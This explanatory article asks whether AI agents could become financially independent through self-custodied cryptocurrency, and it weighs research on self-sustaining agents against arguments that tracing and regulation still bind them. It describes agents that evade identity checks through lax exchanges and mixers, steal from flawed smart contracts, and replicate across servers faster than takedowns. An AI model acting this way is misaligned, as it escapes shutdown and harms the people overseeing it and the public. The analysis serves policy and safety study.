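# Cryptocurrency self-custody and blockchain traceability: can an AI become financially independent?

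## Private keys, public ledgers and bank controls

Cryptocurrency is money recorded on a blockchain, a shared public record that many computers maintain together without a bank or central operator. To spend it, the holder signs the payment with a private key, which is a secret number. Keeping the key oneself, instead of leaving it with an exchange or another company, is called self-custody. Software can also store a key, and companies now offer wallets for AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision.

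People disagree about whether such a wallet could make an AI system financially independent, meaning able to earn money and pay its bills without a bank or owner being able to interfere. Some think it could, because the private key works without anyone's permission. Others doubt it because most blockchains record every payment permanently and publicly, and because buying most things with cryptocurrency requires going through intermediary companies.

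### What a bank can do to a customer

A bank account is a conditional promise by the bank. The bank can refuse to open an account, and it must by law verify the customer's identity, a check known as KYC ("know your customer"). Once the account is open, the bank monitors payments and can delay one, reverse one that went to the wrong recipient, or freeze the whole balance. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, call this a chokepoint because people generally have to hold and move state-issued currency through financial institutions, so those institutions and the governments that regulate them always have a point at which to intervene.

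An AI system cannot pass the first step, because the law does not treat it as a person who could be a customer. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) lists what a software agent would need before a conventional financial firm could deal with it, including account opening, money-laundering screening and a settlement of who is liable for its actions. Agents already make card payments, but they use cards that belong to someone else. According to *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, letting AI agents pay for purchases* (2026), an agent using the wallet, launched in November 2026, never sees the card details, and the human subscriber approves each purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint scan.

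Several of these controls do not apply to money held under a private key. The holder creates an address alone, so nobody can refuse to open one or ask for a passport. No institution can reverse a payment. Whether the money can be frozen depends on the coin. Monitoring is easier for outsiders, because anyone can read a public ledger, while only the bank and authorities with legal powers can see a bank's records. The ledger shows addresses rather than names.

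### One payment on two ledgers

Suppose that an AI agent owes 0.003 bitcoin to a company that rents it a server. It needs a key first, and making one takes no registration. The agent's software picks a random number $k$ of about 256 bits, the private key, and uses it to multiply a fixed point $G$ on an elliptic curve:

$$K = k \cdot G$$

The result $K$ is the public key. A computer can calculate $K$ from $k$ almost instantly, but nobody knows a practical way to calculate $k$ from $K$. The software derives an address from the public key, usually with a hash function (a one-way scrambling of data to a fixed length), and the agent gives out this address to receive payments. To authorise a payment, the software combines the private key with the payment details to produce a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches it, and the check reveals nothing about the private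 key. A signature for a payment of 0.003 bitcoin to the server company cannot authorise any other payment.

Bitcoin's ledger is a list of transactions rather than accounts. Each transaction creates outputs, which are amounts of bitcoin locked to an address. An output stays unspent until a later transaction uses it as an input, and that transaction must spend the whole amount. Suppose a customer paid the agent 0.010 bitcoin in a single output. The agent's transaction uses that output as its input and creates two new ones: 0.003 for the server company and 0.00695 that returns to one of the agent's own addresses as change. The remaining 0.00005 is the fee for the miner, the operator who adds the transaction to the ledger.

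The computers in the network check that the old output exists, that no earlier transaction has spent it, that the signature is valid, and that the new outputs do not add up to more than the old one. From then on, the 0.010 is spent and the two new outputs are unspent. The agent's wallet software calculates its "balance" by adding up every unspent output that the agent's keys can sign for.

Ethereum, the largest network after Bitcoin, does keep accounts, storing a balance and a counter of outgoing transactions for each address. If the agent holds 0.10 ether (Ethereum's own coin) and owes 0.03, its signed transaction specifies the recipient, the amount, the next counter value and the most it will pay in fees, which Ethereum's users call gas. The network deducts 0.03 ether plus the fee from the agent's account and adds 0.03 to the recipient's, so there is no change to send back. The counter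 prevents anyone from reusing a signed payment.

An investigator tracing bitcoin has to work out which addresses belong to the same owner, because Bitcoin wallets commonly send change to a new address. Ethereum users tend to keep one address, so their history is in one place. Both networks' records are permanent because, as Marino and Juels explain, nobody can erase or modify a transaction once the nodes, the computers that each keep a copy of the ledger, have agreed on it.

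Ethereum and the networks modelled on it also run smart contracts, which are programs stored on the ledger that can hold and send funds. USDC, a coin that the company Circle issues and pegs to the dollar, is a smart contract with its own table of balances. A payment in USDC is a signed instruction to the contract, which lowers the sender's balance and raises the recipient's.

### Whose key, and whose coin

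The agent in the example has its own key, but many cryptocurrency owners leave their coins with an exchange. The exchange holds the keys, owes the owners the money, and can lock their accounts much as a bank can. Coinbase, a large American exchange, offers this arrangement for AI under the name Coinbase for Agents. According to Coinbase's documentation, the agent trades and pays from the user's existing account, with no separate wallet to create or fund.

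An agent's control over its funds depends as much on the kind of coin as on where the key is kept. Bitcoin and ether are native coins, which have no issuer. Marino and Juels note that nobody can halt a payment in such a coin without controlling most of the network's nodes, which is hard to do. A stablecoin, a token pegged to a currency, usually has an issuer, which can write the power to block payments into the token's contract. Marino and Juels generally argue that blockchains defeat bank controls by design, but they acknowledge that stablecoin contracts allow the issuer to blacklist addresses and to freeze or confiscate funds. An agent could hold the only copy of the key to ten thousand USDC, and the contract could still reject a transfer signed with it.

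| A bank's power | Native coin, own key | Stablecoin, own key | Coins left with an exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse an account | Nobody has it | Nobody has it | The exchange |
| Demand identity | Nobody, as long as the coins stay on the ledger | Nobody, as long as the coins stay on the ledger | The exchange |
| Monitor payments | Anyone, by address | Anyone, by address | The exchange, by name |
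| Reverse a payment | Nobody has it | Nobody directly, though some issuers can confiscate | The exchange, within its own books |
| Freeze the balance | Nobody has it | The issuer | The exchange |

Holders convert cryptocurrency into bank money through an off-ramp, a service that many countries require to check customers' identities. A mixer is a service or program that pools many users' funds to hide which withdrawal belongs to which deposit. A privacy coin is a cryptocurrency whose ledger hides senders, receivers or amounts.

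### How agents get wallets

The crudest method is to have the agent generate its own private key. The developer guide for Base, a blockchain that Coinbase launched, advises against this. The key then appears in the agent's conversation, where logs and other software can capture it. Anyone who obtains the key can empty the wallet, and the funds cannot be recovered. The products available in 2026 therefore keep the key away from the agent, which sends requests to a wallet service that does the signing. With AgentKit, Coinbase's toolkit for programmers, the developer obtains a credential for Coinbase's wallet system, and the agent, according to Base, "never touches private keys directly".

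A wallet service is also a convenient place for an owner to set limits. Coinbase's product for agents, presented in February in *Introducing Agentic Wallets* (Reppel and Nickerson, 2026), lets the owner cap what the agent may spend per session and per transaction. According to Coinbase, the service also checks every transfer against American sanctions lists and blocks forbidden ones before they reach the blockchain. Circle divides the key into two shares, both needed to sign, and shows the agent neither. Circle's *Agent Wallets* also offers daily or monthly limits and lists of addresses the agent may or may not pay.

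Fireblocks, which supplies wallet systems to companies, places the least trust in the agent. Its payment agent has no spending cap in its own code, and in *x402 agent spending controls* Fireblocks tells customers to rely on the wallet service's rules instead. The general reason, according to Gong, is that whoever holds an ordinary private key has unilateral control, while an agent acting for someone else should have delegated authority that its principal can narrow or revoke.

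The Block's *Coinbase for Agents sets up dedicated accounts for AI bots* reports that Coinbase designed its limits partly around what happens "if your AI goes rogue". PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026) covered further owner controls in November.

Reppel and Nickerson describe their wallets as "true self-custody". If "self" means the AI, the term overstates its control, because the keys stay in secure hardware inside Coinbase's infrastructure, a human sets the limits, and the agent may only make requests. Circle more accurately says that the user retains custody.

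Still, the limits apply only to money that stays in the product. Marino and Juels observe that an agent could in principle write its own wallet tools from common programming libraries. If its owner lets it pay any address, it could send money to one whose key it generated itself. A daily cap would slow these transfers, and a list of approved recipients would prevent them unless someone on the list forwarded the money to the agent's address.

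### The x402 payment standard

Agents that buy things with these wallets often do so through x402, a standard that Coinbase started. The name refers to 402 "Payment Required", a status code that HTTP's designers reserved but websites hardly used. According to Coinbase, the agent first requests something from a server, such as a price feed. The server responds that payment is required and lists the price, the recipient and the payment options it accepts. The agent's wallet signs a payment, and the agent repeats its request with the signed payment attached. A third party, called the facilitator, verifies the payment for the server. The server then does the work, has the facilitator settle the payment on the blockchain, and delivers the result.

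Cloudflare, a large provider of web infrastructure, explains that the buyer needs a wallet but no account or password. The facilitator never holds the money. Cards are a poor fit for purchases this small. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) gives the example of a flat 30-cent fee in Visa's American price list, which would take nearly all of a 31-cent payment.

USDC is the most common currency for x402 payments. The payer signs an authorisation, and the facilitator broadcasts it and pays the gas, so an agent does not need ether. The ledger records a plain USDC transfer, while the request and the reply stay off the blockchain. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) concludes that an x402 payment looks the same on the ledger as any other authorised transfer of that type. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in July that a new body with 40 members, including established payment companies such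 as Visa, Mastercard and American Express, had taken over the standard, which also covers card payments.

Headline payment counts overstate the amount of genuine trade. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted 136.7 million x402 payments on Base between September 2025 and June 2026, worth $44.1 million in total, or about 32 cents each. Using the ledger to trace the money, they found that in 21 per cent of the payments a wallet paid itself or the money moved in a closed loop. Another 64 per cent moved between addresses that shared a source of funds or had some other link. Some of these linked payments may be a wallet company's internal bookkeeping, and neither group is evidence of agents buying things. Only $187,861 demonstrably reached a service that the researchers could name, and their upper bound for genuine trade is $20.3 million.

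### When an agent pays its own way

A full wallet does not make an agent independent if someone has to keep filling it. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, a preprint from April which argues that such systems are a near-term possibility, define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that sustains its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources, without ongoing human participation. They turn the financial part into an inequality:

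$$\mathbb{E}[R] \;\geq\; C_{\text{inf}} + C_{\text{tool}} + C_{\text{cloud}} + C_{\text{tx}} + C_{\text{retry}}$$

The left side is expected revenue over a period such as a day or a week. The right side is the costs over the same period: inference (running the language model), outside tools, rented servers and storage, transaction fees, and computing wasted on failures and retries.

Qu and colleagues cite two figures that allow a rough comparison of an agent's costs and earnings. The developers of the model MiniMax M2.5 say it costs about a dollar an hour to run under certain configurations, or $168 for a week of continuous use. Separately, a developer reported that his agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. Taken at face value, these figures would leave about $32 a week for all costs other than inference, but the earnings are self-reported and nobody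 has run that combination.

The inequality uses averages, so an agent can satisfy it and still run out of money in a bad week, which is why Qu and colleagues want the agent to keep reserves. The inequality's transaction cost covers only blockchain fees, with no separate term for converting cryptocurrency into bank money. An agent whose suppliers accept only cards or bank transfers would also have to pay for that conversion, or would have no way to pay them.

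Qu and colleagues place agents on four levels of independence:

- Level 1: the agent uses tools but lives off a sponsor, who supplies the accounts and the computing and can end the whole thing by revoking a credential.
- Level 2: the agent holds and spends funds on its own and passes the cost test. It still depends on a particular host, so whoever runs the machine can switch it off, however rich it is.
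- Level 3: the agent copies itself to new machines. It persists if it starts copies faster than others take them down, which the preprint writes as $\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$.
- Level 4: the agent also revises its own strategies, tools and code as platforms and markets change.

Level 2 describes financial independence, which requires both income and control over funds. An agent using a capped Coinbase wallet might earn more than it costs to run, but it could still spend only what its owner allows. If an agent has its own private key but no income, it can operate only until its balance runs out.

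### Four separate questions

Much of the disagreement about AI and cryptocurrency comes from treating an answer to one of four questions as an answer to another: who can move the money, who can see it move, who can stop it, and what it can buy.

An agent with sole control of a key to some USDC on Base can move the money. Everyone can see the amount, the time and both addresses, but not who is behind them. Ling and colleagues stress that the ledger doesn't show who controls a payment, and one operator may run many wallets. Circle can stop the money by blocking the address, and the host can stop the agent by switching off its machine. If the agent held ether instead, only the host could stop it.

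Coinbase's catalogue of x402 services gives a rough idea of what an AI can buy. In June 2026 it listed 25,163 offers on Base. Ling and colleagues traced these to 811 recipients, of whom 249 had ever earned at least $10. When they contacted the 910 web hosts behind the offers, 474 still replied with a request for payment.

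## The case that self-custody puts an AI beyond banking controls

The fullest statements of this case come from people who find it worrying. Marino and Juels published their position paper in July 2025 and have revised it since; they want researchers to develop safeguards before giving agents cryptocurrency. Qu and colleagues describe self-sustaining agents so that governments can prepare for them, and say they are not recommending that anyone build one. Neither group sets out its argument in numbered steps, but taken together the two papers come to roughly this:

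1. Whoever or whatever has a private key can receive and spend cryptocurrency, and nobody checks its identity first.
2. No bank, company or government can freeze a native coin, or halt or reverse a payment made in one.
3. The ledger shows addresses, not owners, so outsiders cannot reliably tell which payments an AI has made.
4. An AI can avoid or get around the exchanges and stablecoin issuers that do have powers over money.
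5. An AI can earn or steal enough cryptocurrency to cover its running costs.
6. It can buy the computing it needs with that cryptocurrency.
7. It can start new copies of itself faster than others shut them down.

An AI system could therefore get, hold and spend money, and keep running, without any bank, company or government being able to cut it off.

Marino and Juels argue mainly for the premises about money (1 to 4), and Qu and colleagues for those about staying in operation (5 to 7).

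### What blockchains add to an agent's powers

Marino and Juels name three properties that set cryptocurrency apart from bank money: sovereignty (no bank can intervene), immutability (nobody can alter the record) and pseudonymity (the ledger shows only addresses). Immutability also applies to programs, so a fraudulent smart contract can keep attracting victims after the agent that wrote it has stopped running. An address looks the same whether its holder is a person or a program, so software can be pseudonymous too.

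They illustrate the resulting harms with an agent that is told to increase its cryptocurrency holdings and does so by launching a pyramid scheme as a smart contract.

Marino and Juels describe a harm they call autonomy, in which nobody may be able to stop the agent. The contract stays on the blockchain and the proceeds keep arriving. They think it may be nearly impossible to prevent an agent from trading ordinary coins to pay for servers. This trading need not be a crime, but the agent could later use the servers for cyberattacks.

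The next harm is anonymity. Investigators may be unable to work out which agent wrote the contract, in which case they could not find the agent to switch it off. They might also fail to notice anything. An AI that had escaped its developers' control could raise money through routine trades that look like everyone else's, and researchers would not know how many such systems there were.

Smart contracts also let strangers trade without trusting each other, which is the source of automaticity. A contract can hold a payment and release it as soon as the seller meets the conditions. An agent could use one to hire people who would otherwise doubt that it would pay, including criminals. It could also buy computing from an honest company that never learns its customer is an AI. In the pyramid-scheme example, the agent puts some of the proceeds into a bounty for a crime, and the offer stays open even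 if someone shuts the agent down.

An AI might seek money whatever its final aim, because money helps with almost anything. Marino and Juels give this standard argument about instrumental goals, which are goals an agent adopts because they help with something else. An AI might also make its own wallet. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has included setting up a Bitcoin wallet in its tests of whether a model could copy itself and survive on its own.

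### The reply about exchanges and stablecoins

Marino and Juels respond to the objection that an AI will eventually have to deal with a regulated company by arguing that users already get around controls on cryptocurrency. They accept that governments can exert control where cryptocurrency is exchanged for bank money, goods or another cryptocurrency, and over companies that keep customers' keys. But some exchanges enforce identity checks poorly or operate from countries that do not require them. Some stablecoins that people can use for real-world payments involve laxer checks than a bank account. Mixers can hide where money came from before it reaches an exchange. A person could instruct an agent to use these methods, or the agent could learn to use them.

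This makes their conclusion conditional. An agent may be free to use the blockchain as it likes, but only if it learns to evade the checks.

Marino and Juels's argument is weaker against stablecoin issuers, who can freeze funds. They list this power among the "gaps" in blockchain sovereignty and propose that issuers use it to require proof of human approval, such as a biometric check in a phone app, before an unusual payment goes through. Agents could try to trick people into approving such payments, a problem Marino and Juels leave to further research. An agent could also avoid issuers by holding native coins.

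Marino and Juels concede other gaps too. The public ledger can expose the people behind addresses. Ethereum's operators have rolled back the ledger at least once, so it is not completely immutable, and programmers can build an emergency exit into a smart contract. Marino and Juels say all these gaps would make the harms milder. They also acknowledge the view that an AI agent merely carries out frauds that people already commit on blockchains, but reply that agents can operate at far greater scale than human fraudsters and may pursue goals that nobody gave them.

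### Income, servers and copies

Qu and colleagues focus more on how an agent would keep itself running. The agent could collect payment for freelance work, online publishing or trading in a wallet that needs no identity check. It would then use the same wallet to pay for a language model and rented servers from suppliers that accept cryptocurrency.

Even if an agent can pay its bills, whoever runs its machine can shut it down. Qu and colleagues propose that the agent save until it can afford to rent a second server, send over its code, memory and keys, and start a copy there. The copy works, earns money and copies itself in turn. Shutting down one machine then leaves the other copies running.

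This works only if the copies meet the preprint's condition for persistence, $\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$, which means new copies must start faster than existing ones are taken down. Money limits how fast new copies can start. Suppose each copy earns $30 a week after costs, and setting up a new one costs $60. Each copy can afford one new copy every two weeks, a rate of 0.5 a week, so the population grows only if the average copy survives more than two weeks.

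Even a population that meets this condition can die out through early bad luck. Qu and colleagues stop at the inequality, but the simplest mathematical model of births and deaths gives a figure for this risk. If copies start and stop at random and independently of one another, a population that begins with $n$ copies eventually dies out with probability

$$P(\text{extinction}) = \left(\frac{\lambda_{\text{takedown}}}{\lambda_{\text{spawn}}}\right)^{n}$$

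If the average copy in the example lasts four weeks, the takedown rate is 0.25 a week. A population that starts with one copy then has a 50 per cent chance of dying out, and one that starts with four has about a 6 per cent chance. The risk would be higher if a cloud company that recognised one copy could shut down the rest on the same day.

Who controls the money also depends on how the developer sets up the AI's copies. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements. In the first, all the copies share one wallet with the developer, who can stop them from reproducing by withdrawing the funds. In the second, each copy has its own wallet, and the developer has no control and earns no profit. In the third, each copy keeps a private wallet but pays the developer a share of any surplus. Qu and colleagues expect the arrangements that pay the developer to appear first, because developers have a reason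 to build them. The fully independent version might come from someone running an experiment, much as Bitcoin began.

They do not think governments and cloud companies could prevent such agents altogether, and write that centralised control "affects prevalence, not existence". An agent can spread its copies across companies and countries, and the threat of legal liability works poorly against a developer who has walked away or whom nobody can identify.

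### Theft as a source of income

An agent that cannot find honest work might steal, and cryptocurrency is unusually exposed to theft by software. Smart contracts hold money directly, their code is often public, and they pay out without human review. A flaw in the code can therefore let someone take the money. In November 2025 an attacker used a rounding error in Balancer, a cryptocurrency trading application, to steal more than $120 million.

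The best-known evidence that AI can find such flaws is a study published in December 2025 by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested AI agents on contracts that attackers had already robbed, using simulated copies of the blockchains so that no real money moved. Three models (Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) together produced working attacks on 19 of the contracts robbed after the models' training data ended. That was more than half of those contracts, and the attacks were worth up to $4.6 million in total. Two flaws accounted for 92 per cent of that sum, so a thief's income would be very uneven.

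That result shows what agents could have taken from contracts with known flaws, but a thief has to find the flawed contracts first. Xiao and colleagues therefore also ran agents on 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. The agents found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in simulated takings. Running GPT-5 on the whole set cost $3,476, which left an average profit of $109 per successful attack. Four days later, a real attacker independently found one of the flaws and took about $1,000, confirming that it was usable in practice.

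A profit of $218 from nearly three thousand contracts would not fund an agent for long. Xiao and colleagues expect attacks to become more profitable, because most of the cost went on contracts where the agent found nothing, and newer models need less computing for each successful attack. The models they tested are also a year old. But developers can use the same agents to find and fix flaws before thieves exploit them. Marino and Juels cite a newer benchmark, from 2026, of agents' tendency to exploit smart contracts, and call it promising but incomplete.

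### Which premises could fail

The premise that a key is enough to spend cryptocurrency follows from how the technology works. The claim that nobody can freeze a native coin nearly does too, the exception being a rare agreement among a network's operators to change the record. The remaining premises are empirical. An AI's payments might be easier to recognise than Marino and Juels suppose, or regulators might close the lax exchanges. Too few suppliers might accept cryptocurrency. Cloud companies might learn to find copies of the AI quickly, or the AI might not earn enough.

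Qu and colleagues find little evidence that agents can support themselves over long periods in realistic conditions, and they know of no comprehensive benchmark that measures both what an agent earns and what it spends. Agents also tend to build on their own early mistakes, so long jobs go wrong more often than short ones. An agent that rewrites its own code may lose abilities.

Existing examples give this case little support. The AI agent Truth Terminal promoted a joke cryptocurrency called GOAT until the agent's holdings were worth more than $1 million. Qu and colleagues count it as partly self-sovereign, but they note that most such systems depend on joke coins for their income, and that a platform could cut off that income by changing its policy.

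Qu and colleagues measure AI's ability to do ordinary paid work by citing a score of 2.5 per cent on the Remote Labor Index, but that score is now badly out of date. The index, run by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, consists of 240 real projects from freelancers on Upwork, including architectural drawings, animations, logos and data analysis. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, human experts compare the AI's work with the freelancer's, and the score is the share of projects in which a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good.

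The best score was 2.5 per cent when the index launched in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that it had reached 15.8 per cent by July 2026. *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news report from Welingelichte Kringen, states that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 41.3 per cent on 10 November. The next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 21.3 per cent.

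The project prices allow a rough estimate of profit, which the score doesn't measure. The median project paid $200. An agent paid for 41.3 per cent of jobs at that price would average about $83 per job attempted. In July the Center for AI Safety allowed Claude Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project, so an agent with the same costs could easily lose money on typical work. A few projects paid much more, which raises the mean price to about $633. If the agent succeeded equally often at every price, it would average about $261 per job attempted and could make a comfortable profit. Profit therefore depends largely on whether the agent can do the expensive jobs and how much of its budget it uses.

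The test also leaves out much of a freelancer's work. The agent receives a complete brief and all the files, and Scale AI excluded projects that require talking to the client. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, conclude that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could take over whole professions.

Qu and colleagues accept that the difficulty of earning a living helps explain why no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet. But they argue that an agent needs to be profitable at only one narrow kind of work, or for only some of the time, and that falling costs will make more kinds of work profitable.

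## The case that traceability and regulated gateways still bind it

People who think financial controls still reach an AI accept that it can hold a private key and spend with it, but they doubt that this gives it much independence. Investigators, financial regulators and blockchain analysis companies argue that an AI's payments leave a permanent trail, and that large sums eventually pass through a regulated company. Some academics add that an AI with a wallet still runs on a computer that someone can switch off.

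### Tracing back from one identified payment

Suppose an AI agent earns and spends bitcoin for two years without anyone linking it to its addresses. It then pays someone to sell 0.05 bitcoin at an exchange that checks its customers' identities. Investigators who obtain the exchange's records can link that payment to a named person and question them. They can also trace the coins back through earlier transactions, however long the agent waited to sell, because the ledger is permanent. They still have to infer which of the earlier addresses belonged to the agent, a step called clustering.

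The US Treasury's *Innovative Technologies to Counter Illicit Finance Involving Digital Assets* (2026), a March report to Congress, describes how the government and many financial firms already trace cryptocurrency. Commercial tools attach names to addresses, score the risk of dealing with them, and add information from outside the ledger, such as IP addresses. They also look for laundering patterns. In a peel chain, for example, someone moves a large balance through a series of new addresses and sends a small part of it elsewhere at each step, often to an exchange. A launderer with 10 bitcoin who peels off 0.2 at a time needs about fifty steps. An AI agent could do this much more easily than a person, but tracing software can recognise the pattern in either case.

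TRM Labs' *Autonomous AI Agents and Financial Crime* applies the argument to AI. The company accepts that an agent could split money among dozens of addresses, swap it for other coins and move it to other blockchains before anyone noticed, but maintains that this makes tracing harder, not impossible. Investigators would ask who controlled the wallet, who configured the agent and who profited. The ledger helps with the wallet and the profits, while evidence about the configuration would come from server logs and cloud companies' records. If the agent has no owner, those records may lead only to a machine, but finding it could be enough to switch the agent off.

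An agent's speed is a bigger problem for recovering money than for tracing it. Investigators can still trace transfers a year after an agent made them in a few seconds, but by then someone may have cashed out the money. TRM Labs says the speed at which thieves moved the funds after the $1.46 billion theft from the exchange Bybit in 2025 affected both the investigation and the recovery.

TRM Labs sells tracing tools to investigators and compliance teams in more than 50 countries, so it has a commercial reason to say both that AI crime is growing and that tracing works. The US Treasury is more cautious, reporting that such tools often rely on probabilistic rules, may miss some addresses and blockchains, and become less reliable when money crosses from one blockchain to another. The industry has no common standard for methods or evidence, so some financial firms compare results from several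 tools, and some save screenshots as their record of a finding.

### Where large sums meet regulated companies

A blockchain trail is most useful when it leads to a company with legal duties. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets standards against money laundering, and its *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) explains how they apply to exchanges and other firms that hold or transfer cryptocurrency for customers. In the United States, such firms generally need an anti-money-laundering programme and must comply with sanctions. According to the US Treasury, they may also have to collect and share information about the sender and recipient of a transfer of $3,000 or more. The American sanctions list has included cryptocurrency addresses since 2018, so companies can check a payment against the list before accepting it.

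TRM Labs thinks the "real bottleneck" for launderers is the off-ramp, where cryptocurrency is exchanged for bank money, with its identity checks and the networks of people who lend criminals their accounts. In *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index*, published in August 2026, it reported that it had not yet seen ransomware gangs, who lock victims' data and demand payment, use AI to launder the proceeds on a blockchain. The likely reason is that existing swap services and mixers already automate that work.

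The company also cites JadePuffer, an attack that the security firm Sysdig disclosed in July. An AI agent stole credentials and encrypted the victim's data with nobody directing the technical work, but it left the victim no reliable way to pay. This is weak evidence for the power of banking controls, because the agent could have set up a working system for negotiation and payment without a bank.

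Criminals can also cheat the identity checks. TRM Labs has seen them sell AI-made identity documents for opening exchange accounts, and services that defeat "liveness" checks, in which customers prove to a camera that they are real people. The US Treasury says that some countries have weak rules or no rules for exchanges, and that criminals seek out exchanges that don't ask for documents.

An AI might not need to move large sums. In Qu and colleagues' example, an agent spends $168 a week running its language model, far less than a thief laundering millions would need to convert. An AI could sell its cryptocurrency in small amounts, or sell none if its suppliers accepted it as payment. FATF calls direct payments between self-custody wallets a key vulnerability because no regulated company takes part, and it reports cases in which criminals used stablecoins to buy prohibited goods without cashing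 out. It has little data on how common such purchases are and urges governments to watch whether they spread.

### Freezing money without catching its owner

Authorities can sometimes stop money without finding the person or machine behind it, because stablecoin issuers and exchanges can freeze it. FATF reports that several jurisdictions have adopted measures such as requiring issuers to build freezing and blacklisting into their coins' smart contracts. The US Treasury has asked Congress to consider a "hold law", which would legally protect firms that voluntarily hold suspicious assets during a short investigation. Courts can also order the forfeiture of criminal proceeds.

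Thieves who hold bitcoin or ether, which have no issuer, often swap them for stablecoins before converting to bank money. One reason, the Treasury suggests, is that brokers who convert cryptocurrency privately may prefer stablecoins. The issuer can freeze the stablecoins for as long as the thieves hold them. An agent that keeps its savings in bitcoin would run the same risk whenever it had to pay a supplier in USDC.

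Public ledgers make illicit cryptocurrency transfers visible, but that is far from enough to stop them. TRM Labs used those ledgers to estimate that $158 billion in illicit cryptocurrency still moved in 2025.

### Why a wallet does not make an agent autonomous

The academics' argument, from *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), is about the computer an agent runs on. Most contributors to the survey, first published in June, belong to the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a research group whose members work at several universities. The survey lists five misconceptions or half-truths. One is that a wallet makes an AI agent autonomous because the agent can then earn, spend and "survive" on its own.

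Allen and colleagues think this claim confuses two meanings of autonomy. Intelligence autonomy is the ability to act on one's own perception and learning instead of following fixed rules. Execution autonomy is resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown, which a smart contract can have. Today's agents have considerable intelligence autonomy but may have no execution autonomy, because an administrator can shut down the servers they run on. Giving an agent a wallet doesn't make it more intelligent or harder to shut down.

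The agent gains automation, meaning it can trade and pay without a person approving each step. It does not need a blockchain for that, since programs can also use ordinary payment systems. Allen and colleagues do see one advantage in a blockchain, which can process an AI's payments on the same terms as a person's, even if someone wants to block them.

The same survey warns of "unstoppable autonomous agents", which nobody can shut down. Someone might release one deliberately, or an ordinary agent might escape its restricted environment and copy itself. Allen and colleagues cite experiments in which models made working copies of themselves on the same machine. Spreading to outside servers was harder, and in tests by Black and colleagues, models managed many of the separate tasks, such as starting a rented cloud server, but could not complete the whole process. Identity verification was a particular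 obstacle, which supports the regulators' case. However, these tests date from 2025, and newer models may do better.

The warning is consistent with the point about automation, because an agent whose wallet cannot protect one server could still use it to pay for copies of itself on others, as in Qu and colleagues' scenario. Allen and colleagues consider how to detect and shut down such a distributed agent an open research question.

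They also identify a gap in the rules on payments. American guidance from 2013 classifies companies that exchange virtual currency as money transmitters, but not people who only spend it. Regulation has therefore applied mainly where users convert between cryptocurrency and bank money. An agent that pays other agents from its own wallet may never make such a conversion. If no person directs its payments, it is unclear whom the authorities would pursue.

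Ari Juels worked on both sides of this debate. He wrote the 2025 position paper with Marino and edited the survey with Giulia Fanti, so the two works are not independent. They are compatible because the position paper is about what an agent could do if it learned to evade controls, while the survey's passage on wallets is about what a wallet does by itself.

IC3's industry and foundation partners supported the survey, and Juels is also chief scientist at Chainlink Labs, which develops services that connect smart contracts to outside data. These ties give some contributors a reason to be optimistic about blockchains. The survey's criticism of agent wallets goes against that interest, which makes it somewhat more credible.

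### An AI has no liberty or reputation to lose

Financial law relies heavily on fear of consequences, such as prison and a ruined career for a money launderer. An AI cannot go to prison, and it can abandon a bad reputation by creating a new address. Allen and colleagues say that AI agents respond less than people to financial, legal and reputational concerns. They also point out that a bad reputation comes too late to prevent the harm that caused it. If tracing works only because it leads to punishment, it should work much less well against an AI.

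Many of these controls, however, act on the money or on third parties. Allen and colleagues note that Circle and another stablecoin issuer, Tether, already freeze tokens in response to sanctions requests. A freeze works whether or not the holder fears punishment. Exchanges and cloud companies, unlike an AI, have businesses and reputations to protect. TRM Labs says that because an AI is not a legal person, investigators should look for those responsible for it, who could be its developers, its operators, anyone who profited, or infrastructure providers who knowingly helped.

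Smart contracts already pose a similar problem, since the threat of prison can't deter a program. Allen and colleagues describe a hypothetical contract that offers a reward for vandalising the Washington Monument. Before the crime, the vandal sends the contract a scrambled record of a distinctive detail of the planned crime, such as a red balloon. Afterwards, the vandal reveals the detail, and the contract pays if a language model finds it mentioned in news reports.

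Allen and colleagues think that tracing payments and blacklisting funds can work against such contracts, unless the people involved use privacy tools. The service that connects the contract to the language model could also refuse the request, and neither measure depends on deterring the contract.

North Korea's hackers test how well financial controls work against people whom punishment hardly deters, since their government is unlikely to hand them over. According to the US Treasury, they stole at least $2.8 billion in cryptocurrency between January 2024 and September 2025. They moved the money through mixers, decentralized exchanges and several blockchains before cashing out. Investigators could attribute the thefts and follow much of this laundering, and the hackers still had to find someone to convert the coins. Even so, North Korea has made billions of dollars from such thefts, which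 suggests that financial controls can hinder an actor that doesn't fear punishment but do not reliably stop it. An AI without a state behind it would have fewer people to help it cash out, though it might also need much less money.

TRM Labs's approach also assumes that someone is responsible and that investigators can find them. But the developer may have abandoned the agent, as Qu and colleagues imagine, and a cloud company that does not know its customer is an AI has not knowingly helped it. The controls would then depend on whether hosts, issuers, exchanges and suppliers could recognise the agent or its money.

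### The points in dispute

Most of the disagreement comes down to six factual questions:

1. Can an AI keep its private key where the operator of its machine cannot read or use it? If it cannot, the host controls the money as well as the machine.
2. How reliably can investigators work out which addresses belong to the same actor, and who or what that actor is?
3. Once investigators have traced money, how often can someone freeze or seize it before it moves on, and what can they do about native coins?
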